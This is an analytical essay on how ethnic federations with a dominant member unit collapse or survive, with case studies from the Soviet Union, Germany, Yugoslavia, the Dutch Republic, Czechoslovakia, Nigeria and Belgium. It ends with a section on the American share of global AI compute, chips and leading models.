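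Gorbachev also proposed a new union treaty. Russia at first wanted the republics to negotiate it without the central government. On 17 March 1991 voters in nine republics supported a renewed union by about three to one, but Russians voted the same day to create a directly elected Russian presidency. That spring the nine republics and the Soviet government agreed on the outline of a looser union, in talks known as "9 plus 1".

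Yeltsin won Russia's presidential election on 12 June 1991. Gorbachev had become Soviet president by a vote of deputies and had never stood in a popular election. Hughes reports an argument by the political scientists Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan that federations are in danger if their first fully free elections are regional rather than national. The effect was especially strong in the Soviet Union because Russia held over half the population, so Yeltsin could claim to speak for more people than anyone else in the country.

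### The coup and the last four months

On 18 August 1991, two days before the first republics were due to sign the treaty, senior Soviet officials detained Gorbachev at his holiday home. The next morning they announced that they had taken power. Valentin Pavlov, the Soviet prime minister and one of the plotters, later justified himself by listing the ways Russia had undermined the Soviet government. He thought the real issue was whether the Russian government would replace the Soviet one.

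Yeltsin called the coup illegal and, from the Russian parliament building, claimed command of all army, KGB and police units on Russian territory. The plotters planned to storm the building, but key units refused to take part, and the coup failed within three days. Hale recounts that General Aleksandr Lebed had advised Yeltsin to claim command of the whole Soviet army in Russia instead of asking soldiers to disobey. The soldiers could then see themselves as following lawful orders from another commander. Even a popular provincial governor couldn't have made that claim.

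The failed coup left Gorbachev in office but with little power. Russians dominated the temporary bodies that governed the Union, and Yeltsin's prime minister, Ivan Silaev, became head of the provisional Soviet government. For a few months the Soviet Union looked rather like Bismarck's Germany, with the largest member's government also running the central government.

This alarmed Ukraine's leaders. Their parliament had declared independence on 24 August, subject to a referendum on 1 December. Two days later Yeltsin's press secretary raised the possibility of Russian claims on Ukrainian territory, and his vice-president soon did the same. On 30 August the Ukrainian leader, Leonid Kravchuk, asked publicly whether the new Russian-dominated institutions could defend other republics' interests. He used the threats to win support for independence, and about 90% of voters chose it. Voters had many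 other reasons to vote yes, including the economy and the coup, so we can't tell how many votes the fear of Russia added.

Even then a smaller union was possible. Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbaev, and the other Central Asian leaders wanted to preserve a union. Yeltsin hoped a looser arrangement would keep some tie with Ukraine, so on 8 December he joined the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus in declaring the Soviet Union at an end and founding the Commonwealth of Independent States. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

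The Soviet constitution gave all fifteen republics the same right to leave. If Ukraine had left, a diminished union would have remained, but Russia's departure ended the union, which is why the Central Asian republics became independent.

### How much of this was about Russia?

Hughes objects to blaming the Soviet collapse on federal institutions. Those institutions had lasted for decades, including the decades after Stalin, when the state used much less force. He gives more weight to leadership, to events spreading from one country to the next and to outside intervention. Gorbachev allowed open criticism and competitive elections long before his economic reforms could produce benefits. Soviet troops killed demonstrators in Georgia in 1989, Azerbaijan in 1990 and Lithuania in 1991, but Gorbachev was unwilling to rely on force to hold the country together.

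This seems right about the timing. Russia was just as large in 1971 as in 1991, so its size can't explain why the union fell when it did. It's hard to imagine the RSFSR declaring sovereignty under Brezhnev.

Gorbachev's choices don't explain as well why the union broke up completely instead of shrinking. He might have lost the three Baltic republics, or even several more, and still led a large state. Hale points out that most rival explanations are about why the smaller republics wanted to leave, such as past independence, foreign borders or relative wealth. None of these explains why Russia helped to end the union. Russia's dominance made the Soviet Union much less able to survive Gorbachev's reforms, but the breakup also depended on someone starting them.

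### Why the Russian Federation held together

Many observers expected Russia to break up next. It had about 32 regions designated for ethnic minorities, covering 53% of its territory, and it was going through much the same economic crisis. Hale (2005) argues that Russia survived because it had no core region. Most ethnic Russians lived in 57 separate regions with no common government.

The Russian regions resented subsidies and privileges for the ethnic republics, a complaint much like Yeltsin's own in earlier years. In 1993 Sverdlovsk, Yeltsin's home region, declared itself the "Urals Republic". After the financial crisis of August 1998, many regions controlled prices or stopped goods from leaving, and some issued crude currencies of their own. One newspaper estimated that in 2000 as much as 30% of regional legislation violated federal law.

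The regions couldn't combine, however. Rich ones paid into the federal budget and poor ones drew on it, so they disagreed about money. The federal government used these divisions by signing 42 treaties, each with its own terms, with individual regions and republics between 1992 and 2001. When Sverdlovsk tried to bring its neighbours into a larger Urals republic, Moscow made a separate deal with one of them, Orenburg, and helped to defeat the project. Yeltsin could also give the ethnic republics better terms than the Russian regions, because no Russian leader could do to him what he had done to Gorbachev.

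Dividing the largest group saved the state but did little to protect the units' autonomy. Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, faced the same disunited governors and used their weakness to take power back from them. He withdrew many of the treaties, appointed seven envoys to oversee the regions and removed the governors from the upper house of parliament, one of the few places where they could easily meet. Hale used Freedom House's ratings to decide which countries were democratic enough to count, and Freedom House has rated Russia "not free" since 2004, the year he published his list.

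### Testing the count

Seven collapses out of fourteen against none out of thirteen is unlikely to be luck. If core regions made no difference, the chance that all seven collapses would fall among the countries that had one is 3,432 in 888,030, or about 0.4%. (There are 888,030 ways to pick seven countries from 27, and 3,432 ways to pick all seven from the fourteen.)

That calculation treats the 27 cases as independent, which they aren't. Nigeria accounts for three of them and Pakistan for two, and the three communist federations fell within about a year and a half of each other. Two-member unions are also a problem. One member has a majority unless the two are exactly equal, so these unions count as having a core region almost automatically, and they end as soon as either member leaves. Seven of Hale's fourteen core-region cases were two-member unions, and none of the other thirteen cases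 was. The table shows the calculation repeated without these groups.

| Cases left out | Collapsed, with a core region | Collapsed, without one | Chance of this pattern by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 0 of 13 | 0.4% |
| The three communist collapses | 4 of 11 | 0 of 13 | 3.1% |
| All two-member unions | 4 of 7 | 0 of 13 | 0.7% |
| Both groups | 2 of 5 | 0 of 13 | 6.5% |

The pattern holds when either group is removed, but removing both leaves only Nigeria in the 1960s and Pakistan in 1970–71 to support it. Pakistan is also a doubtful case, because its civil war lasted just under nine months and Hale reaches his one-year minimum by including sporadic violence after the army's surrender. He admits that Pakistan would otherwise count as a very bloody survival.

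He also acknowledges that experts classify some countries differently. They disagree about whether Mexico's federation has any ethnic basis, for example, and Cameroon's two regions differed mainly in colonial language. Leaving out the doubtful cases doesn't affect his main result, because none of them is a federation that collapsed without having a core region.

The starting dates matter more. Hale counts the Soviet Union only from its regional elections of 1990, which leaves out about 67 of its 69 years. He also counts Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia only from 1990, just before they broke up. Anyone who counted from their founding would conclude that a federation with a dominant unit can last for decades under one-party rule. Hale's figure of one in two is better read as the record of such federations once their regional leaders had to win elections.

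The German Empire is missing because it ended before 1945 and its states weren't ethnic homelands. Military defeat and revolution brought it down after 47 years, but its main member states stayed together in a republic. Prussia was large enough to rival the central government, but its king and prime minister usually held the highest imperial offices as well, so they had little reason to set one government against the other. This arrangement took a lot of influence away from the smaller states, but it also protected the union from dual power.

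### The table since 2004

At the time, Hale could say that no ethnic federation with a core region had survived for even close to twenty years, but Belgium, Bosnia and Tanzania had all passed twenty years by 2015. Hale had already noted that foreign troops were propping up Bosnia, and that Belgium and Tanzania had elaborate rules for sharing power.

Tanzania arguably shouldn't be on the list. Zanzibar has its own government, but the mainland, where the great majority of people live, has none apart from the Union's. Hale left out Burma for that reason. Tanzania's survival may still support his theory, since a core without its own government can't create dual power.

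Serbia and Montenegro broke up after Montenegro voted for independence in May 2006, with 55.5% in favour. This raises the count to eight collapses out of fourteen, though *Federation as a Method of Ethnic Conflict Regulation* (McGarry and O'Leary, 2004) notes that the country was no longer strictly a federation after it became a confederation in 2003.

Ethiopia is the most troubling case among the federations without a core region. Its largest region, Oromia, had about 37% of the population in the 2007 census, against 23% for Amhara, a gap well under 20 points. From 2020 to 2022 the federal government fought a war against the northern region of Tigray that may have killed hundreds of thousands of people. Government continued in the rest of the country, so this wasn't a collapse by Hale's definition. Ethiopia had also lost the "partly free" rating he required by then. Hale's finding of no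 collapses in this group still stands, but a federation that avoids collapse can still go through a devastating war.

### A dominant people or a dominant unit?

The political scientist Brendan O'Leary seems to reach almost the opposite conclusion from Hale. He argues that a stable federation needs a dominant people, or *Staatsvolk*, unless its peoples share power. An article from the Forum of Federations, an organisation that studies federal government, applies this idea to the communist federations, none of which had a people with an overwhelming majority that could have held the country together in a crisis. Russians were just over half of the Soviet population, but they are about 85% of the Russian Federation's.

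O'Leary's claim is about a dominant people, while Hale's is about a dominant unit. Both theories predict that a country like Russia, whose dominant people is spread over many provinces, will survive. Both also predict trouble for the Soviet Union, where Russians were a bare majority and had their own republic. Hale relies most on comparing these two cases, but the comparison can't show which theory is right, because the Russian share of the population and the way Russian territory was divided changed at the same time.

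Countries where the theories disagree are more useful. Nigeria has had neither a dominant people nor a dominant unit since its civil war, and it has been through several coups without breaking up, which favours Hale. The German Empire had a large German majority and a dominant Prussia, and it stayed together, which favours O'Leary. Neither case is decisive, but the way the Soviet Union ended somewhat favours Hale. Russia's elected leaders did much to pull the union apart, which is odd if a larger Russian majority would have held it together.

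McGarry and O'Leary also think that democracy is crucial, and that scholars are wrong to condemn all multinational federations because three communist ones failed. Anderson's *Ethnofederalism* (2014) found that ethnic federations have succeeded more often than not. According to the summary of his results in Global Observatory's *For Ukraine and Iraq, the Case for Ethnofederalism* (2014), 10 of 41 failed after 1945, and none of the ten was fully democratic at the time, with the partial exception of Serbia and Montenegro.

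Anderson's failure rate of about one in four is much lower than Hale's one in two for federations with a core region, mostly because Anderson counts a wider range of countries. Of his 41 cases, 21 are otherwise unitary states that gave autonomy to one region, and only two of those failed. In eight others, the dominant group was divided among several units, as in Canada and India. None of these failed, which agrees with Hale's results. The remaining twelve are federations organised around a homeland for each major group, and eight of them failed, a higher rate than Hale's.

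Research on inequality between regions measures a different outcome, conflict within federations. In *Diversity, Disparity, and Civil Conflict in Federal States*, Wibbels (2006) studied 22 federations from 1978 to 2000 and argued that the effects of local taxation, central subsidies and shared party control on conflict depend on a country's wealth and ethnic make-up. A federation can have a lot of this conflict without being in danger of collapse. In India, most of the conflict came from six of the 35 states and territories.

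This work is still a useful correction to Hale, who defines a core region by population alone. Earlier studies that found no link between inequality and civil war had measured inequality between individuals, whereas Wibbels compared regions. In the Soviet Union, the subsidies that helped Central Asia also gave Russia its main grievance. A federation whose richest unit is much smaller than Russia could face a similar problem, and Hale's 20-point test would miss it.

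None of these counts can fully separate the effects of federalism from those of the divisions that led countries to adopt it. In 31 of Anderson's 41 cases, a centralised state had already failed. Anderson (2016), in *Ethnofederalism and the Management of Ethnic Conflict*, argues that where ethnic federations failed, usually no other system could plausibly have succeeded. This is a good argument against abolishing such federations, but Hale recommends keeping them and dividing the largest unit.

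## Which safeguards against a dominant member have worked?

Federations have tried other safeguards besides dividing the largest unit. Some have capped its votes or given every member the same number. Others have let minorities block laws or guaranteed them half the cabinet. But a dominant member may be strong enough to ignore these rules. In 1880 the smaller German states outvoted Prussia by 30 to 28 on stamp duties but still lost, because nobody could make the chancellor comply.

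### Why some rules hold

Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that a limit on government lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect it. They have a reason to do so when they expect the people the limit protects to resist a breach together. But a breach seldom hurts everyone equally, so getting everyone to resist is hard.

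*The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) starts with a simple society of one sovereign and two citizens. The same model can describe a federation with one dominant member and two small ones, A and B. Suppose the dominant member takes revenue worth 3 from A. Each small member loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both take part. If A resists alone, it loses 4. If B helps, A loses only 1, but B also loses 1 to stop something that wasn't hurting it.

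B might still help A if it fears being attacked next and expects A to help in return. With these invented numbers, B would lose 1 by helping now, and A's help would later cut B's loss from 3 to 1. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if B thinks a later attack on itself is more likely than not. The dominant member can reassure B with promises or give it some of A's revenue.

The small members also have to agree on what counts as a breach. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people can punish wrongdoing together without a central enforcer, but only if they share a clear, stable and open standard for what is punishable, and it applies to everyone. A formal check can provide such a standard, so it has some value even where no court can enforce it. If Berlin had changed Bavaria's beer tax without Bavaria's consent, every German government would have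 recognised the breach. They would have found it much harder to agree that Prussia was using its influence "too much".

*The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* offers a different explanation. It points out that constitutional rules have often had no effect, and argues that rulers are restrained by the administrators they need to carry out their policies. The Soviet coup of August 1991 fits this view, since it failed when key army units refused to storm the Russian parliament. The two explanations are compatible, because a soldier is more likely to refuse an order if he expects the public to support him. But if the second is right, who commands the police and collects the taxes matters as much as how many members object.

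Any safeguard can also go too far. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, 2007) describes two dangers that every federation faces, and reducing one increases the other. The centre may be strong enough to overawe the units, or so weak that they leave the common work to each other until the system falls apart.

### How many members have to stand together

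Suppose a leader has a share L of the total strength, and n followers of equal size share the rest. Each follower then has (1 − L)/n. If k followers change sides, the remaining ones have (n − k)(1 − L)/n between them, while the leader's side has L + k(1 − L)/n. The remaining followers are stronger only if

k < n(1 − 2L) / (2(1 − L)).

If the k followers stay neutral instead of joining the leader, the limit is twice as high. The table applies both versions.

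| Leader's share | Number of followers | Share of each follower | How many can join the leader | How many can stay neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 45% | 5 | 11% | None | None |
| 50% or more | Any | Varies | No coalition is strong enough | No coalition is strong enough |

If the leader holds 30%, two defections to its side produce a 50–50 tie. If it holds 45%, one defection puts its side ahead by 56% to 44%. If one follower instead takes neither side, the other four have 44% against the leader's 45%.

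This arithmetic overstates the followers' power. It adds up their strengths as if five armies fought as well as one army of the same total size. It also leaves out the losses they would suffer even if they won. A coalition with 55% of a federation's soldiers could probably defeat a leader with 45%, but few governments would start that war over a customs tariff.

Prussia had about 60% of Germany's people and soldiers. Holland paid about 58% of the Dutch Republic's common budget, and Flanders has a similar share of Belgium's population. Rules have still restrained Holland and Flanders to some extent, so a member's strength is not all that matters.

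### Separate deals

A leader can prevent a coalition from forming against it by winning over a few followers. With 30% of the strength, it needs two of seven followers, and with 45% it needs only one of five. It can reward them with what it takes from the others. Followers have a reason to accept quickly, because once the leader has enough partners, it doesn't need to offer the rest anything. If each follower expects the others to accept, even a small offer may be enough.

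Bismarck had this advantage in 1870, when rivalries among the southern German states kept them from bargaining with him as a group.

A federal centre can use the same method against its units, as Moscow did in the 1990s by signing separate treaties with regions. According to Hale, Moscow also used money transfers to buy off or punish troublesome regions.

### Capping and splitting Prussia's votes

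After the revolution of 1918, Hugo Preuss, the lawyer who drafted Germany's new constitution, wanted to divide Prussia into several states. The new Prussian government opposed him, and many politicians feared that a separate Rhineland would fall under French influence. Prussia stayed whole, and the Weimar constitution of 1919 restricted its votes instead.

A new council, the Reichsrat, replaced the Bundesrat. It gave states votes roughly by population, but no state could have more than two-fifths of the total. (The satellite organisation INTELSAT later set a similar cap for its largest member.) The Prussian government also controlled only half of Prussia's votes. Prussia's provincial administrations appointed the other delegates, who could vote as they liked.

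Splitting Prussia's votes between its government and its provinces did more to restrain the government than capping them. By the early 1930s, Prussia had 26 of the 66 votes, or 39%, compared with 29% under the Empire, so the cap alone was not much of a restraint. If all 26 delegates had voted together, Prussia would have needed only eight of the other states' 40 votes for a majority of 34. But the Prussian government could count on only 13 votes, so it needed 21 more from the other states and its own provinces. Provincial delegates did sometimes vote against it.

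Separating the offices probably mattered even more. The emperor was gone, and the chancellor no longer normally headed Prussia's government. Equal suffrage also replaced Prussia's three-class franchise, and a Social Democrat, Otto Braun, led Prussia for most of the years from 1920 to 1932, usually in coalition with the Catholic Centre Party and the liberals. National governments changed often in those years, and some were well to the right of his. Prussia's government had become a separate center of power in Berlin, with the largest police force in Germany.

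Braun's coalition lost its majority in the Prussian election of April 1932. The Nazis became the largest party. They and the Communists together held a majority of the seats but would not govern together, and no other majority was available, so Braun's ministers stayed on as caretakers. On 17 July, street fighting during a Nazi march through Altona, then a Prussian city next to Hamburg, killed 18 people. Three days later President Paul von Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that put Chancellor Franz von Papen in charge of Prussia. Papen dismissed the Prussian ministers, and the army took control of Berlin and the surrounding province. The Prussian police did not resist, and the ministers did not ask them to.

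The limits on Prussia's votes made no difference, because the decree did not need the Reichsrat's approval. Prussia challenged the decree in the constitutional court, and Bavaria and Baden joined the case because Papen could do the same to them. In October the court ruled that Prussia had not failed in its duties to the nation, but that the president could still appoint a commissioner to restore order. Braun's ministers could still represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, but Papen kept control of its ministries and police.

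The two southern states had done what Weingast's argument requires, recognising a breach against another member and objecting to it, even though they had often resented that member. But they objected in court, while the centre had the army and the Prussian administration obeyed the centre. The outcome is easier to explain by how administrators behaved than by the number of members.

In 1932 the national government threatened the German states, and only Prussia was large enough to be a serious obstacle. Mill had worried instead that an overlarge state would dominate the rest. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Prussian police were already under national control, and Hermann Göring took charge of them at once. The national government took over Bavaria and the remaining states that spring, and a law of January 1934 ended the states' powers.

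A federation that weakens its largest unit may also weaken the only unit that can resist the centre. But even an intact Prussian government might not have stopped Hitler, because it had no majority and a general strike would have been very risky with millions unemployed.

### Equal votes in Yugoslavia

Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution gave its members unusually strong formal checks. The country had six republics and two autonomous provinces within Serbia, Vojvodina and Kosovo. As Hughes explains, any of these eight units could block a decision in the federal parliament, and parliament couldn't meet properly if one delegation stayed away. After President Tito died in 1980, a collective presidency took over, with one member from each unit and a chairman who changed every year.

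Serbia had about 42% of the population but one of the eight votes, and its provinces had two more. This was close to dividing the largest unit, and many Serbs resented it. Hughes adds that large Serb minorities in Croatia and Bosnia had no autonomy, although Serbia's minorities did. Slobodan Milošević, who took control of Serbia's party in 1987, used this resentment to build a mass following.

In October 1988, crowds supporting Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, forced out the leaders of Vojvodina. Montenegro's leaders fell in the same way in January 1989. In March, with police and tanks in the streets, Kosovo's assembly gave up most of the province's autonomy. Serbia now controlled four of the eight votes in Yugoslavia's federal presidency, though neither the number of votes nor the rules for counting them had changed.

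The other republics had several months to react. Slovenian politicians protested publicly about Kosovo, but the federal leadership approved emergency measures there, and most republics let Serbia have its way, hoping that would satisfy it. Like B, they had not yet lost anything themselves.

Serbia's bloc held four votes in Yugoslavia's presidency, enough to block decisions but too few to make them alone. Hughes writes that the presidency needed unanimity, but in the crises of 1991 a majority of five was enough. When the army asked for emergency powers in March, Bosnia's member, Bogić Bogićević, refused to give Serbia's bloc the fifth vote, though he was himself a Serb. In May, Croatia's member was due to become chairman, and Serbia's bloc withheld its votes. Hale regards this refusal as the death knell of the federation. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence in June, and Hughes notes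 that the unanimity rule then prevented the federal parliament from acting on Slovenia's departure.

Equal votes protect the smaller units only if each unit chooses its own leaders. The Soviet republics lacked this protection from the beginning because the party chose their leaders in Moscow. In Yugoslavia, the same problem appeared within six months, when one member learned how to replace the leaders of others.

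### Equal votes in the Dutch Republic

The Dutch Republic lasted for more than two centuries, until 1795, with a member, Holland, that was just as dominant. Under the quotas set in 1616, Holland paid about 58% of the common budget, while Friesland, the next largest contributor, paid less than 12%. Yet each of the seven provinces had one vote in the States General, and war, peace and new taxes were supposed to need every province's agreement.

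Holland often got its way in the Dutch Republic. Its chief official usually ran the Republic's foreign policy, because other governments knew that Holland paid for the fleet. In 1654 Oliver Cromwell, who then ruled England, wanted a promise that no prince of Orange would again be stadtholder, an office that combined military command with influence over appointments. The States General would not have agreed, so Holland's leader, Johan de Witt, had Holland's own assembly make the promise in secret. The other provinces were furious when they found out.

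However, stadtholders twice forced Holland to give way. In 1618 Holland was recruiting its own soldiers in a religious dispute. Most of the other provinces supported the stadtholder, Maurice of Nassau, who disbanded these troops and arrested Holland's leader, Johan van Oldenbarnevelt. A special court had him beheaded the following year. In 1650 Holland tried to dismiss regiments it was paying for. Maurice's nephew, William II, imprisoned six of Holland's politicians and sent an army towards Amsterdam, and Holland backed down on the troops. William died that November, and Holland left the office of stadtholder vacant for 22 years.

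Holland lost both times, though the coalition arithmetic implied that it could not. Its 58% was a share of the money, and soldiers it paid still followed the stadtholder. Holland was also divided. Eighteen towns and the nobility each had a vote in its assembly, and in 1618 Amsterdam sided with Maurice against Holland's own leader. When the largest member is divided in this way, its effective strength may be well below half.

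Holland also needed the inland provinces, which lay between it and the Spanish armies, and later the French, so it had good reason not to drive them away.

The small provinces kept their own taxes, courts and governments throughout, a better record than Bavaria's and far better than Ukraine's. The drawback was that the Republic made decisions slowly. The quotas hardly changed from 1616 until the 1790s, even as the provinces' wealth shifted, and by the 18th century several provinces were badly behind with their payments. Sometimes the members could act only by setting aside the unanimity rule, as when they made peace with Spain in 1648 over Zeeland's objections.

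### A minority veto in Czechoslovakia

Czechs outnumbered Slovaks by about two to one. A law of October 1968 turned Czechoslovakia into a federation of two republics and protected Slovakia from being outvoted. In one chamber of the federal parliament, each republic had 75 seats, and the two halves voted separately on important subjects. By Hughes's figures, 38 deputies from either republic could block a law on those subjects by withholding their votes, and 31 could block a constitutional amendment, because a law needed 38 votes in each half and an amendment needed three-fifths, or 45.

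Slovak deputies in Czechoslovakia's federal parliament could veto constitutional changes, but for twenty years this hardly mattered because the Communist Party decided how deputies voted. After the party fell in 1989, deputies began to use the veto. Thirty-one Slovak deputies, about a tenth of the parliament, could block any constitutional change, just when the country needed a new constitution.

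Economic reform made agreement harder. Hale reports that the reforms of 1990–92 cut subsidies to Slovakia, and that Slovaks saw them as mainly helping the Czech economy. Slovakia had more of the obsolete arms industry, as Hughes notes, so it lost more jobs under the same policy. In the June 1992 elections, Václav Klaus came to power in the Czech republic and Vladimír Mečiar in Slovakia. Klaus wanted to speed up the reforms and keep a working federal government, while Mečiar wanted slower reforms and a much looser union. In July, Slovak deputies used their blocking votes to prevent President Václav Havel's re-election.

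Klaus and Mečiar then negotiated a separation, which took effect on 1 January 1993. They held no referendum, and Hale says majorities of both Czechs and Slovaks would have preferred to keep the federation.

The veto worked in that it kept the Czechs from imposing a constitution on Slovakia, and the separation was peaceful. But it could only stop decisions, and each side could wait for the other to give in. The larger republic may also lose patience first. Klaus seems to have preferred a smaller state because he couldn't govern the larger one.

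In the early United States, each state's veto over amendments blocked small changes until the other states were ready for a very large one. Under the country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, every amendment needed the approval of all thirteen states. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) recounts that Congress asked in 1781 for a 5% duty on imports to secure foreign loans, and Rhode Island's refusal effectively killed the plan. The paper suggests that if any of the proposed amendments had passed, the states might not have called the convention of 1787, which abandoned the Articles altogether.

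### Dividing the giant

Nigeria became independent in 1960 with three regions and added a fourth in 1963. The Northern Region had about 55% of the population. Soldiers, many of them Igbo officers from the east, overthrew the government in January 1966, and northern soldiers staged a second coup in July. Massacres of Igbos in the north followed, and the Eastern Region prepared to secede.

On 27 May 1967 Nigeria's military ruler, Yakubu Gowon, replaced the regions with twelve states, six of them in the north. In a speech Hale quotes, Gowon called "the present structural imbalance" the main obstacle to stability and regretted that circumstances did not allow a vote. He came from a small northern minority, and groups like his had wanted their own states for years, so he had allies in the north. The northern politicians who might have stopped him had lost their offices when the army took power.

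The plan was also meant to weaken the east. It split the Eastern Region into three states, which left the Igbo state without a coast and put much of the oil in the other two. The east declared independence as Biafra three days after the decree, and the civil war lasted until January 1970. Dividing the north did not prevent the war, and the decree may even have brought the declaration forward by threatening the east.

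The effects of dividing Nigeria's regions into smaller states came later. No later Nigerian government has faced a region with half the country's people, and nothing like the Biafran secession has happened again. Hale, following the political scientist Donald Horowitz, adds that much of the political competition moved to the new states, where people who had once voted as a bloc competed with each other. In 1975 an official panel recommended further division to reassure minorities, and by 1996 Nigeria had 36 states and a capital territory.

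The constitution of 1979 built on this division by requiring a winning presidential candidate to have the most votes and at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states, so the north alone could no longer choose the winner. The rule caused trouble immediately, because two-thirds of 19 states is twelve and two-thirds. Shehu Shagari reached a quarter in twelve states but not in a thirteenth, and the Supreme Court accepted this as enough.

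McGarry and O'Leary write that the evidence for redrawing borders in this way so far comes from one "rather uninspiring" case, Nigeria, and that most existing federations would probably need "military dictators or one-party states" to do it. Groups that already have a homeland rarely let anyone break it up. Nigeria's record is mixed. Soldiers governed for most of the period from 1966 to 1999, and most states depend on oil money that the federal government collects and distributes. On the third test, money and staff, a Nigerian state is weaker than the old regions were. Hale is right that the division removed the danger of another collapse of the same kind, but it would be hard to copy, as McGarry and O'Leary argue.

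The German government did not manage to abolish Prussia in 1919, when Prussia could still refuse. The Allied powers occupying Germany formally abolished it in February 1947, calling it a bearer of militarism and reaction, but by then little of it was left. The Nazis had taken away its self-government, Poland and the Soviet Union had taken its eastern provinces, and the occupiers had already formed new states from much of the remainder.

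The result has been stable. Germany's largest state, North Rhine-Westphalia, has a little over a fifth of the population and six of the 69 votes in the modern Bundesrat. If the other 15 states were equal in size, five of them could side with it and the remaining ten would still be stronger. Under the Empire, Prussia was stronger than the other 24 states combined.

### Power-sharing in Belgium

Belgium has kept its dominant unit and limited what a majority can do. About 58% of Belgians live in Dutch-speaking Flanders and about a third in Wallonia, which is mostly French-speaking. The rest live in Brussels, which is officially bilingual, though French is much more common there than Dutch.

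Belgium's cabinet must have equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister. Laws on the structure of the federation need a majority of each language group in parliament, as well as two-thirds of all votes. If three-quarters of a language group declare that a bill would seriously harm relations between the communities, parliament suspends it, and the evenly divided cabinet has 30 days to propose a solution. Parties have rarely used this "alarm bell", probably because ministers settle most such disputes beforehand.

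French speakers couldn't enforce these rules by outvoting the Flemish, who are a clear majority. But the Flemish are a minority in Brussels, where similar rules protect them. They hold half of the ministries in the regional government, not counting its head, and 17 of the 89 seats in the regional parliament. If Flemish parties ended equality in the national cabinet, French-speaking parties could do the same in Brussels. Each side can punish the other quickly and without force, which comes close to what Weingast means by self-enforcing.

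Brussels also gives Flanders a reason to stay in Belgium. McGarry and O'Leary, who doubt that states can usually redraw borders to calm ethnic conflict, think Belgium may be an exception because Brussels belongs to neither side. Flanders would not want to secede without the city, which lies inside its territory and is its official capital, but most people in Brussels do not want to leave with it.

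The rules make Belgium very slow to form governments. After the June 2010 election, the parties took 541 days to form one. The country managed fairly comfortably because the regions run schools, public works and much economic policy, and because it shares a currency and many of its laws with other EU members. A federation that had to raise an army during that time would have had much more difficulty.

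### What each safeguard depended on

| Safeguard | Case | Result | Condition on which it depended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped and split votes | Prussia, 1919–32 | Prussia no longer controlled the council, but the centre seized its government in 1932 | A centre that respected the states' governments |
| Equal votes and vetoes | Yugoslavia, 1974–91 | Serbia controlled four of eight votes by 1989, and the federation collapsed | Leaders whom the largest unit could not replace |
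| Equal votes and unanimity | Dutch Republic, to 1795 | Small provinces kept their self-rule for two centuries, with slow decisions and unpaid quotas | Divisions inside Holland, a rival military leader and shared enemies |
| Minority veto | Czechoslovakia, 1968–92 | Czechs could not impose a constitution, and the two republics separated peacefully | Enough agreement to replace what the veto blocked |
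| Dividing the largest unit | Nigeria, from 1967 | No second collapse, but states that rely on federal money | A military government able to impose the division |
| Dividing the largest unit | Prussia, 1947 | No German state has dominated the federal republic | Total defeat and foreign occupation |
| Power-sharing | Belgium, from 1993 | The federation has survived, with long delays in forming governments | Majorities in different places, so that each side could retaliate |

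## Does AI have one clear leader today?

The United States is clearly ahead of other countries in AI, but no company that builds AI models has stayed in front for long. These comparisons rely on different evidence, mostly hardware counts for countries and test scores for companies.

### The American share of compute

Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, is easier to count than most other sources of strength in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traces chips through customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China makes itself) and about 18% in all other countries combined. In an earlier count of large chip clusters, from May 2025, Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China.

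The American share of new compute has been growing. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investor newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but under 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish what a country's companies do from what happens on its territory, and warn that neither alone establishes government control. For American compute, the two measures agree. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though some of it is abroad. The total American-owned share must be higher, because these five don't include SpaceX, which owns the world's largest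 AI data centre.

China can use more compute than these figures show. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. If the customs records missed all of these chips, China's share would be about 15% instead of 10%.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that these rentals supply two-fifths of China's compute, and describes a new American rule, from November 2026, meant to restrict them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the share lower, at about 22% in 2026 (1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents), according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. Adding rented compute to Epoch's 10% would raise China's share to between 13% and 17%, still far behind the United States.

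### Chips, models and researchers

American companies design most of the world's AI chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of all AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States therefore leads in designing and using AI chips but does not have the same control over their manufacture.

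China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch estimates that Nvidia would then have about 11 times as much usable high-speed memory and about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, which multiply to a roughly hundredfold advantage.

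The best models are American too, by a smaller margin. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as the best American ones did six and a half months earlier. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time. So other countries together have nearly a fifth of the world's compute but train hardly any of the leading models.

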